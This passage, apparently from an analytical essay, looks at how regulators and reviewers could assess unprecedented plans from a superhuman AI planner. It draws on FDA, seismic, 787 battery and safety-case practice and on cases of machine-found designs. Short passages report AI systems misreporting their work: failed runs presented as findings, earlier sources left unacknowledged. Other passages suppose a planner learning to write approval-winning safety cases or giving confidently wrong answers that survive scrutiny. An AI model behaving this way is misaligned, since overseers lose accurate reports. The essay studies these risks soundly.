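3. It proposes a class. For class II, it also drafts *special controls*, which are requirements specific to this type of device, such as a particular performance test.
4. It submits its evidence, which may include laboratory tests, a hazard analysis of any software and clinical trials.
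5. The FDA checks within 15 days that the file is complete, then reviews the substance. It aims to decide within 150 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions.
6. The FDA grants the request if the controls give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. Otherwise the device stays in class III and the manufacturer may not sell it.

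Insufficient data are enough for a refusal. The FDA doesn't have to show that the device is dangerous.

Congress created the De Novo route in 1997, but manufacturers rarely used it for the first 15 years. *Beyond the 510(k)* attributes this partly to a rule that they first had to apply on the basis of the closest existing device and be rejected. They can now go straight to De Novo if they find no existing device on which to base an application.

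The list of risks depends on precedent almost by definition, because a manufacturer can't reasonably be expected to know about a kind of harm that nobody has seen. Clinical trials depend on it less because manufacturers have to report every patient's adverse reactions and complications, including ones they did not predict. A trial of the water network at six stations would be useful for the same reason, if the company recorded everything unusual and not only tank levels.

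Once the FDA grants a request, the device can serve as a predicate for later devices. The first manufacturer therefore has to prove much more than later ones, which can rely on their devices' equivalence to the first. If the first review missed a flaw, later devices with the same flaw may also be approved. The same could happen if a regulator approved one water company's storage plan and then treated the next nine as equivalent, since the danger of all ten buying electricity at once would appear only with the later plans.

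### Buildings that depart from the code

Ordinary building codes specify what engineers must build, but in performance-based design, engineers agree on how the building must behave and then show that it will. *Alternative Design Procedure (Performance-Based Design) for Seismic Analysis and Design* (2017), from the Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety (LADBS), allows this for tall or structurally unusual buildings, because code requirements written for all buildings can make such designs less safe.

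The design team first discusses the approach with the department and submits its design criteria. The design must then meet two main targets. The building must stay usable after an earthquake that occurs about once in 43 years (a 50 percent chance in any 30 years), and it must be very unlikely to collapse in one that occurs about once in 2,500 years (a 2 percent chance in any 50 years). The engineers choose in advance which parts will bend or yield in a severe earthquake and make the rest stronger.

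An independent panel reviews the work. It includes a structural engineer and a specialist in soil and ground motion. For buildings over 40 storeys, or with unusual structures or materials, the Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety adds a university professor who researches that kind of structure. Under the department's *Structural / Seismic Peer Review Protocol* (2020), the design team may not employ the reviewers, be working with them on another project or have been in a lawsuit with them. All messages between the reviewers and the design team go through the department, and a log records every comment and reply. The panel writes three letters of approval, one each for the design criteria, the assumed ground motions and the finished design.

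The Los Angeles rules would have made it much harder for the three Tacoma Narrows reviewers to accept the design without checking it. But a panel in 1938 would probably have approved a criterion that covered only steady wind, and the bridge would have met it.

Performance-based design also relies on past experience. The reviewers must have worked on similar buildings, and engineers often take the limits for a beam or column from published tables, unless they test the part in a laboratory. The city gathers new experience by requiring instruments in new buildings that engineers designed by simulating an earthquake moment by moment. The LADBS's *Structural Monitoring Equipment in Buildings Designed with Nonlinear Response History Procedure* (2023) sets standards for these instruments.

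### The 787's batteries

On 7 January 2013, cleaners on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston noticed smoke in the cabin. A mechanic found flames at the battery of the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after its main battery, the same model, failed in flight. Regulators grounded the 787 worldwide for more than three months, according to AIN's *Japan Fails To Isolate Cause of 787 Battery Meltdown* (2014).

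During certification, Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent hot gas or liquid about once in 10 million flight hours. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) reports that this happened twice before the whole fleet had flown 52,000 hours. At the estimated rate, the chance of two or more such events in that time was roughly 1 in 74,000. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the estimate, or about 200 times if the estimate applied separately to each of the aircraft's two batteries.

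The estimate came from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries. It had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. A record like this can justify a very low estimate. If those cells had run continuously for two years, one could be 95 percent confident that an eight-cell battery in the same use would vent less than once in 10 million hours. But GS Yuasa didn't properly check whether the record applied to aircraft, where cells go through changes of altitude and different charging cycles. The NTSB found no documented comparison between the two uses.

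A second mistake made the consequences worse. Boeing assumed that if one cell short-circuited internally and overheated, the others would not follow. The ventilation system could then deal with the smoke, and only overcharging could cause a fire. This assumption relied mainly on one test in November 2006, when GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell in a prototype battery. The cell smoked and its neighbours warmed up, but they did not vent. Investigators repeated the nail test after the two failures, with these results:

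| Test | Battery case grounded, as on the aircraft? | Temperature | Did overheating spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 50–59°F | No |
| US investigators | No | 158°F | Yes, to every cell |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 158°F | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | Yes | 86°F | Yes |
| Japanese investigators | No | 86°F | No |

The original test used a cool battery that was not wired as it would be on the aircraft, and the overheating doesn't seem to spread under those conditions. Testing the Aloha fuselage in a dry laboratory was the same kind of mistake.

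Boeing wrongly relied on precedent when it set the lithium-ion battery's maximum operating temperature at 158°F, the same limit as for nickel-cadmium batteries. The NTSB found that the lithium-ion cells began to heat themselves at 144°F.

The special conditions had identified the right danger, since the second one prohibited thermal runaway more than five years before the fire. The failure was in showing that the design complied. Boeing's safety assessment relied on an unstated assumption that overheating would stay in one cell, and Boeing's authorised engineers and the FAA missed this in several reviews. No document linked each special condition to the hazards, assumptions and tests involved in showing compliance, which the NTSB thinks probably helped to hide the need for a proper test of thermal runaway. The NTSB recommended that the FAA bring in a panel of independent experts early when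 it certifies new technology. But a joint review by the FAA and Boeing concluded in 2014 that the aircraft was soundly designed and met its intended level of safety.

A development battery had already caught fire in November 2006 while charging at a supplier's building, possibly because of a short circuit inside a cell, and another vented during a test in 2009. As at Three Mile Island, some of the relevant experience existed before the accident, and official reviewers made poor use of it.

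FlightGlobal reported that Japanese investigators never found a specific cause for the second failure, though they concluded that heat from one cell spread to the rest. The 787 flew again anyway, because Boeing had put each battery in a sealed steel box with a pipe to the outside. Boeing also improved the insulation between the cells, but the box protects the aircraft even if an unknown fault sets the whole battery on fire. The draft guidance that Boeing followed in certification had advised building in extra caution wherever a critical assumption could not be fully justified. The box would have been a good way to do this from the start.

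The 787 case shows that a regulator can name the right hazard in advance and still accept a poor argument that the design avoids it. One bad case is weak evidence of how often special conditions fail, though. If the other 13 subjects they covered on the 787 caused no trouble, few people would investigate why.

### Claims, arguments and defeaters

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and engineers in other fields have since developed ways to lay out the reasoning so that reviewers can check each step. Bloomfield and Rushby propose one of the more demanding versions in *Assurance 2.0* (2020).

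The case is a tree. The top node is a *claim*, a statement about the system that can be true or false. Smaller claims sit below it, and *evidence*, such as test results, is at the bottom. At each step, an *argument* explains why the items below are enough to establish the claim above. Bloomfield and Rushby want most steps to be deductive, meaning that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. This usually requires an extra claim that the list of lower claims is complete.

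Boeing did not write its battery assessment in this form, but one can rearrange it:

- Claim: the battery will cause a fire less than once in a billion flight hours.
  - Overcharging will happen less than once in a billion flight hours.
  - Nothing except overcharging can cause a battery fire.

The step from the two lower claims to the upper one is sound. Laying out the argument makes it obvious how much depends on the second lower claim, and that there was very little evidence for it.

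A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish *rebutting* defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, from *undercutting* ones, which show that the evidence doesn't justify the claim. The 2006 fire at the supplier's building might have rebutted the claim about overcharging. The cool, ungrounded battery undercut the nail test. (*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), on the use of a language model to suggest defeaters, has a separate term, *undermining*, for doubts about the evidence itself.)

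To judge a piece of evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. One measure they discuss is

(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)),

where P(e|c) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and P(e|¬c) the probability if it is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence and 0 for worthless evidence. If overheating can't spread, a nail test will certainly show no spread. If it can spread on the aircraft, a cool, ungrounded battery might still show none 80 percent of the time, which gives the test a weight of 0.2/1.8, or 0.11. A hot, grounded battery might show none only 10 percent of the time, which gives 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer labels such as "low" and "high" to numbers. But the question is useful even without them, because it makes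 the reviewer ask whether the test could have gone wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case only if its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts can remain if people have examined and accepted them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to advanced AI. A case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

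This standard is very hard to meet for an unprecedented plan. Bloomfield and Rushby write that a case loses its standing when there may be doubts that nobody knows about, as is normal with such a plan. The search for defeaters also depends partly on experience. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters from published safety cases, so it is in effect a catalogue of how arguments fail. It may apply more widely than a catalogue of broken parts, because testing under the wrong conditions is much the same mistake for a battery as for a water main. The paper left tests with users for later, so the taxonomy's usefulness to reviewers is still unproven.

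### The Nimrod objection

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety assurance had concentrated on showing that it was safe instead of looking for dangerous features. Leveson considers this typical of safety arguments that engineers start when the design is nearly finished. By then nobody wants to find a serious problem, so the work becomes a formality and people accept unsafe designs.

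Bloomfield and Rushby agree that confirmation bias is a natural danger in a document meant to support the system. Outside reviewers help, but they usually arrive late and check only occasionally. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's remedies is a *countercase*, a full argument that the system is not safe, which the team that wrote the original document must then try to answer. An engineer assigned to argue that a 787 battery would burn might well have started with the 2006 fire and asked for a hotter test. But a countercase written by the same team, under the same deadline, could easily become another formality, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not test whether countercases find more flaws.

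Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, reply that the objection describes safety cases done badly. They think engineers should start the case when development starts and keep revising it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because people made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests at the end are only one part of the argument. Leveson wants something similar, although she would put hazard analysis first.

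Another suggestion is to write *risk cases*, which focus on the dangers. Feakins and colleagues report that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.

None of these replies removes the proposer's interest in approval. They seem most convincing where an independent person has the time and authority to demand a test the proposer would rather avoid.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

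AI developers have quickly taken up the idea of safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, and AISI made them a research programme in 2024. AISI researchers have published outlines of safety cases, including one for the claim that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks and another for the claim that developers could control a model even if it were hostile. These are mostly sketches and templates, far less complete than the cases that nuclear operators write.

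Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe two kinds of case against misuse, the deliberate use of an AI to do harm. In an *inability* case, tests show that the AI lacks the skill to help. In a *red-teamed* case, the AI has the skill, but a team of attackers has tried hard to get past its safeguards. They recommend keeping the attackers separate from the people who built the safeguards, to avoid shared blind spots. They say researchers can measure how hard the safeguards are to get past, but need to do more work to relate this to the overall risk.

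Feakins and colleagues think this literature uses the term "safety case" but leaves out much of the method. Most of the AI cases concern the moment of release, so they essentially argue that a model is safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. One published outline gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. Feakins and colleagues also discuss a more basic criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases distort people's judgement and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

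All of this work is about whether an AI model is safe to release, not whether a plan it produces is safe to carry out. An inability case would be little help with a superhuman planner, because people would be using it for its ability. Even if a company had a sound case for releasing the planner, the planner could still produce a water scheme with a dangerous flaw.

### When the planner writes the case

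In all three regulatory procedures, the proposer writes most of the case. For an AI's plan, the company might ask the planner to write it. The planner could list thousands of assumptions, link each one to a test, and rewrite the whole case overnight when a reviewer objected. Software could also easily check for missing links like those in the 787's documents.

The planner would also repeat its own mistakes in the case it writes. For example, it might treat old tank readings as current, and the case may not mention that assumption. Bowkis and colleagues' argument about training suggests that if developers reward a planner for winning approval, it will learn to write cases that win approval. Shah and colleagues also consider an AI that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong but that stand up to human scrutiny. A case written by such an AI would be worse than useless. Even if the case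 is honest, human reviewers might be unable to evaluate parts of it.

A safety case for the water network might contain these claims:

| Claim | Planner's evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Every tank keeps three hours' supply | A thousand simulated weeks | The simulator treats six-hour-old readings as current |
| Old mains can stand the changes in pressure | Forty years of repair records | The pumps used to start twice a day, and would now start thirty times |
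| Operators can run the stations by hand | A successful drill at one station | A software fault could affect all 60 at once |
| No other fault could cut off the water | The planner's own hazard analysis | The planner also drew the diagram it analysed |

Human engineers could settle the first three claims with better sensors, a long trial and a bigger drill. To keep the planner from choosing its own tests, the drinking-water regulator could write the conditions before seeing the case, have the company's engineers collect the evidence, and pay another team to write the opposing case.

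The fourth claim makes the argument complete, and no amount of testing will fully establish it. The regulator could still approve the scheme if the company limited the damage from a fault nobody had thought of, as Boeing did with the steel box. For the water network, this could mean a reserve that the scheduler can't use and a switch in each tank that works without the scheduler. Reviewers of a new tax system would have much more trouble finding an equivalent, and might have to choose between accepting the doubt and refusing the plan.

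## Whether superhuman planning would produce plans without precedent

When regulators write requirements for a new battery or an unusual tower, they draw on what people know about similar things. Reviewers could do the same for a superhuman planner's proposals if the proposals mostly improved on familiar plans, but they would have little to draw on if the proposals resembled no earlier plans. Writers on AI disagree about which to expect.

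Nearly every plan is new in a trivial sense. If each of the water network's 60 stations can be on or off in each of 288 five-minute periods, there are more than 10^5,201 possible schedules for a single day. A company that has run the network for 60 years has tried about 22,000 of them. This doesn't worry its engineers, because most schedules behave much like ones they have used. Reviewers have a problem only if a plan's new features create ways to fail that past cases don't cover.

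### Why a planner might leave familiar ground

Yudkowsky's list for MIRI starts with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It surpassed human knowledge of the game within about a day, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky concludes that human ability is not an upper limit for AI. AI may also not follow human methods, because this kind of training rewards whatever wins. If a strange move works better than a normal one, the program learns to play it.

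People have also explored very little of what is possible. Engineers usually start from the last design that worked, and choose shapes they can calculate and parts they know how to make. These habits prevent accidents but leave most of the alternatives unexamined. If good designs were spread evenly and people had explored 1 percent of the possibilities, there would be a 99 percent chance that the best design was among the unexplored ones. Good designs probably aren't spread evenly, though, since people tend to look near their earlier successes.

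Even a planner that used only familiar methods would probably push a system into unusual conditions. In the simplest planning problems, where every cost and limit is linear, there is always a best plan that reaches several limits at once. Human operators stay further from the limits, partly because they can't calculate them precisely or react quickly. A better planner could keep the water network's tanks, mains and pumps near their limits every afternoon, and the company's records would contain very few afternoons like that.

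Yudkowsky also expects an AI's concepts to be too alien to translate well into human ones. If he is right, a plan written in ordinary words could still depend on dividing up the problem in a way no person would.

### Why its plans might look ordinary

Language models learn mostly from what people have written, and developers then train them partly on whether people approve of their answers. Both kinds of training favour plans that resemble human ones.

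Plans also have to work with the equipment, institutions and people that exist. A water company can install only pumps that somebody makes, and it needs permits, contracts, insurance and staff who can do the work. A plan that uses a new kind of pump also needs a factory to make it, and engineers would want to test the pump before relying on it. Plans will therefore probably contain few new parts, but this does little to rule out new combinations, because a planner limited to existing parts can improve on human plans partly by arranging those parts differently.

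A better plan doesn't have to be a new kind of plan. A superhuman planner might design an ordinary railway and save a fifth of the cost by reading every ground survey, noticing every clash between drawings and ordering materials on the right day. No expert could match the plan, but its reviewers could still compare it with other railways.

Finally, people can refuse plans they don't understand. How often they would do so probably depends on how much better the strange plans are.

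### Move 37 and what people learned from it

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players knew this kind of move, called a shoulder hit, but thought playing it so far from the edge gave the opponent too much territory. AlphaGo estimated a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play there, and some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and it won the match four games to one.

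AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts from millions of recorded positions, then improved by playing itself, so learning from human records did not confine it to human moves. It used a familiar technique in a novel place. A reviewer relying on precedent would probably have rejected the move, so past cases can also lead people to turn down good plans.

A system that learns without human records can still develop strengths that overlap a good deal with human ones. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, then came to prefer some variations of its own. It acquired its skills in a different order from people, learning surprisingly late how to read a ladder, a capturing sequence taught in beginners' first lessons. Attackers later found that strong Go programs could lose a ring of stones in a way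 amateurs easily avoid, so a system with unfamiliar strengths can also make mistakes that people would not expect.

In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tested whether people can learn new concepts from such a program. They searched AlphaZero's network, this time trained on chess, for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse ones. They kept patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that helped another program improve. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on a fresh set of positions afterward.

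The AlphaZero study is evidence against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, since people learned at least some of the concepts from examples alone. But the study included only four players, and the researchers had already discarded concepts they could not teach to another program, so it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's unusual knowledge people can learn.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals more often played moves that had not been recorded before in the same situation. These new moves were also better than earlier novel moves, as rated by a superhuman program. So people had overlooked good moves in a game they had studied intensively for centuries. It would be surprising if water networks, which far fewer people have studied, had no good options left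 to find.

Go players caught up quickly because a game takes a few hours and has a clear winner, so they soon had thousands of games in the new style to learn from. A novel plan for a regional water network might give only one result after several years.

### Designs that engineers did not draw

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used evolutionary search to design a circuit for telling a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. The circuit was limited to 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip and had no clock to keep time. A computer scored 50 designs by trying each one on the real chip, copied the best ones with small random changes, and repeated the process for about 5,000 generations. It made about 250,000 trials in all, out of about 10^542 possible configurations.

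The final circuit performed the task with fewer than 40 cells. Some of these cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. They must have affected the other cells in ways that chip designers normally try to prevent, such as through the power supply. The circuit was reliable over a range of only about 10°C, and it performed worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

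Nobody could have reviewed this circuit properly from its diagram. An engineer would probably have deleted the unconnected cells as useless. Every cell was an ordinary part, but the design depended on interactions that no data sheet listed and on conditions that happened to hold during the trials. The search tested designs only on one chip under those conditions, so it did not select against fragile ones. Thompson later ran the search on several chips at different temperatures, which produced a much more robust circuit.

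Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002) had a similar surprise when they used evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Some of the resulting circuits amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating their own, so they would have failed in a different room.

NASA's evolved antenna caused much less trouble. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and colleagues used evolutionary search to design it for three small satellites that NASA launched in 2006. It looked like a bent paper clip, and an engineer would have been unlikely to draw it. When the planned orbit changed, they produced a new version in about a month. Despite its shape, the antenna relied on standard physics, and because it had one narrow job, the team could measure its signal in every direction in a test chamber before launch.

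Radio chips are a more recent case. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton reported in 2024 that it had trained a neural network to predict how a pattern of metal on a chip would handle radio waves, then used it to search for good patterns. A search took minutes, where a human designer might need weeks. Sengupta says that people can't really understand the resulting shapes, but that the shapes can work better than conventional ones. The method also produces some designs that don't work, and human engineers have to catch them. The group could do this by fully simulating the shapes and by building and measuring some of the chips.

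Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari (2025) used a search program to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. They published 50 designs, some of which outperformed the best human proposals in simulation. One added a ring three kilometres long that circulated the light before it reached the sensor. The researchers needed months to understand why this helped. It used a principle that Soviet physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice. The arrangement was new, but relevant theory was already in the literature. Nobody has built any of these detectors, and a design that works in simulation may still be very hard to keep aligned.

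Where the computer tests its designs affects what kind of surprise they contain. Thompson's search tested its designs on a real chip, so it could exploit physical effects that nobody had written down. A planner that improves its plan in a simulator can't use an effect the simulator leaves out, but it can easily depend on one the simulator gets wrong. Suppose 1,000 schedules for the water network would each save £1 million a year, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically £100,000. The schedule with the best score will appear to save about £1.32 million a year, and the extra £320,000 will all be error. The more schedules the planner tries, the more the simulator's errors will tend to inflate the best score.

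### Language models on open-ended work

Current language models seem much less inventive than these search programs when they do ordinary research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which suggests that a model may be a poor reviewer of its own plans.

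In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A human reviewer could easily recognise this mistake from past experience.

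Owen and Bye (2026) tested novelty more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They chose a recent human invention, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen the method to improve on a strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous count, but only 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

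Both models' reports described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on, which made the work sound more original than it was. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training, based its solution on that paper's method and never mentioned it. A plan can therefore look new to a reviewer because its precedent, which may come with a record of failures, wasn't disclosed. Reviewers should search for earlier versions of a plan themselves, or have a separate system do it, before accepting that there are none.

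These results describe models that are not yet superhuman at the tasks studied, so they are weak evidence about superhuman planners. They do suggest that most plans from current models will be of familiar kinds, and that reviewers will mainly find familiar mistakes in them.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides a very different example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the distribution of prime numbers stays close to its expected pattern. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). A version of 76,000 lines, less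 than half a percent of the original length, followed five days later, and computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it too.

Mathematicians had expected a proof to need something very new. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls that Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, said in March that such a problem would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. As far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof contains no new type of mathematics. It does connect many areas. Zador sorted the steps of five computer-checked proofs into 35 fields, and the Riemann proof came out highest on both of his measures. It covered 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another. (Zador is not a mathematician, and he made the map automatically from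 file names and the names of results, so these figures are rough.)

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. Most of the difficulty is in one estimate about prime numbers, which well-understood methods then turn into the final result. The estimate uses theta lifts, an established way of carrying information from one family of functions to another, but it chains together an extraordinary number of them. For primes up to about x, it links roughly √x lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Claude suggested this length, and Alpöge expects it to astonish other mathematicians. Viewed as a plan, the proof uses a known part at a new scale and in a new combination.

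Opinions still differ on how inventive this was. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and argues that nobody has yet shown the result to be technically innovative. The mathematician Kit Yates calls it perhaps mathematics' move 37 in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026). Mathematicians have had the proof for only two weeks, so either view could change. They have had longer to study an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have worked through that proof, and one called its implications "staggering" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

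The Riemann proof could be reviewed despite its novelty. Marcus puts its length at 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read a page every ten minutes for 2,000 hours a year would need about 21 years to finish. But the organisations behind Lean announced that it had passed their checks within a day. A small program called a kernel tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. The rules are the same for new and familiar ideas, so reviewers don't have to imagine how the proof might fail. The proof also has no physical parts that could wear out, overheat or behave differently in another building.

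People still had to check that the proof was about the right statement and that it didn't exploit a fault in the software, which had been a concern with earlier proofs of this kind. According to Yates, two independent kernels accepted the complete proof, and its main theorems matched the standard statements in Lean's public library. Although reviewers had no experience with an argument like this one, they had plenty of precedent for these checks because the same software has checked a great many other proofs.

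A plan for a water network has no equivalent of a proof checker, since any proof about it would depend on a model of the pipes. Yudkowsky reacted to the Riemann proof by saying that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test (quoted by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). This fits the other cases. Computers produced the most original results where they could easily score millions of attempts, as in Go, circuits and formal proofs, and the least original in open-ended research. If the pattern holds, the most original parts of a superhuman plan will be those that a simulator can score, such as the pumping schedule, while the staffing and contracts may look quite conventional.

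### What it would cost to insist on familiar plans

A simple model shows roughly how much quality people would lose by accepting only plans they understand. Suppose a planner tests a million plans whose quality follows a bell curve. The best will be about 4.9 standard deviations better than the average. If people can understand one plan in ten, and understanding has nothing to do with quality, the best one they can understand will be about 4.4 standard deviations better than average, so they lose about a tenth of the improvement. If they can understand one in a hundred, it will be about 3.9, and they lose about a fifth.

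We would lose more by requiring explanations if the best designs were good because of effects that people don't understand. Thompson would have had to discard his first circuit if he had required an explanation for every cell. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check. People also found these solutions easier to check, but the model was less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer.

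The first good solution is often needlessly complicated. The Riemann proof became more than 200 times shorter in five days while still proving the same theorem. A shorter version isn't necessarily understandable, but reviewers should at least ask for a simpler one before assuming they must choose between safety and performance.

For a plan like the one for the water network, the company could ask for two versions and compare them. Suppose the novel plan would save £6 million a year, and a familiar plan that only shifts pumping to cheap hours on a fixed timetable would save £4 million. If a serious hidden flaw would cost £100 million, the novel plan is worth the extra risk only if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of such a failure. Reviewers may be unable to show that the increase is that small. They would then have a good case for the familiar plan, even though the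 planner is probably right that the novel one is better.

Yudkowsky thinks this choice is unavailable for the tasks that worry him most. In his view, preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI would take an act so powerful that people could not check the plan for it, and he says nobody has named a weaker act that would be enough. His claim covers one extreme kind of task. A water company that turns down the novel schedule loses £2 million a year and can still adopt it later.

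Competition could make the strange plan harder to refuse. If neighbouring companies adopt it and cut their bills, customers and owners will ask why this company hasn't. Moisseiff's bridge design won partly because it cost $4.6 million less than the more cautious one.

### Known parts in new arrangements

The cases can be sorted by what was new in each and what people already knew.

| Case | What was new | What was familiar |
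|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Where the program used a technique | The technique |
| Thompson's circuit | How the cells affected one another | The cells |
| NASA's antenna | The shape of one part | The physics and the task |
| Princeton's radio chips | The shapes of parts | The physics and the task |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | The arrangement | Mirrors, lasers and the underlying theory |
| Riemann proof | The combination of fields and the length of the chains | The individual tools |
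| Language models' research | Very little | The methods |

New combinations are the most common kind of novelty here, and none of the cases depends on a new law of physics. The sample is biased because people write about designs that surprise them and ignore the many that resemble what an engineer would have produced, so a fair sample would probably look more ordinary. But the bias doesn't obviously favour combinations over other kinds of novelty. There is also good reason to expect combinations, because a planner that has learned from every field can connect ideas that no single expert knows all of, and existing suppliers and rules limit it mostly to existing parts.

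New operating conditions seem nearly as likely, since a planner that looks for savings will use up slack. A new scale is possible, but the owner has to agree to it and everyone can see it. Completely new parts are probably the rarest, at least until AI systems also run the laboratories and factories that would make them. Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century reader, faced with a machine built on unknown physics, is therefore an extreme case. Most reviewers would more likely face something like the gravitational-wave detectors, where they know every part but still need months to see why the whole works.

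Failure records would keep much of their value for a plan of this kind, but they would be scattered across industries. A team from the water company might know the records on pumps but not those on electricity trading or control software. Reviewers could ask the planner to name the closest past case for each part and connection, and to list how the plan differs from it. Another team should then look for cases the planner left out, because the models in Owen and Bye's test gave little credit to earlier work.

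Known parts are often easy to test under new conditions. A pump that starts 30 times a day makes 10,950 starts a year. A test bench that starts it every five minutes would reach that number in 38 days. The test wouldn't detect slow corrosion, just as tests in the dry laboratory missed it in Boeing's fuselage, but it would give reviewers a failure rate that applies to the new schedule.

The company can't test the connections between stations on a bench in the same way. To see how 60 stations affect one another under the new schedule, it has to run the network that way or trust a simulator, and the planner will already have chosen the schedule because it does well in the simulator. Reviewers could have a second team build another simulator without seeing the first, and try the plan in both. If the schedule saves £1.3 million in one and £1 million in the other, some of its advantage is probably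 due to an error, and reviewers could start by investigating the difference. Even where the simulators agree, the plan could depend on something neither team knew to include.

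## How much reviews of new designs miss, and whether a margin can cover it

A risk model, like a simulator, covers only what its builders knew to include. Engineers can't list what is missing from a particular model, but they can compare older models' estimates with what happened afterwards. If those estimates were off by a fairly steady factor, reviewers could multiply an unprecedented plan's modelled risk by that factor and judge the plan on the result. Benjamin and colleagues worked out a rule of this kind for NASA, mostly from the history of rockets.

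### Unknown and underappreciated risks

Engineers build a risk model by listing the ways a system could be lost, estimating the chance of each, and adding up the chances. The total is too low if a danger is missing from the list (an unknown risk) or is known but given too little weight (an underappreciated risk).

Benjamin and colleagues count both Shuttle losses as underappreciated risks because engineers knew about the cold seals and the loose foam. Three Mile Island was closer to an unknown risk. In 1975, analysts estimated how often emergency water would fail to reach a reactor's core, but they left out the poor control-room instruments that contributed to the accident.

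Human error divides in much the same way. Analysts expect operators to skip steps and can model this, though they used to misjudge how often it happens. They seldom anticipate an operator doing something the job didn't call for, so they rarely list such errors.

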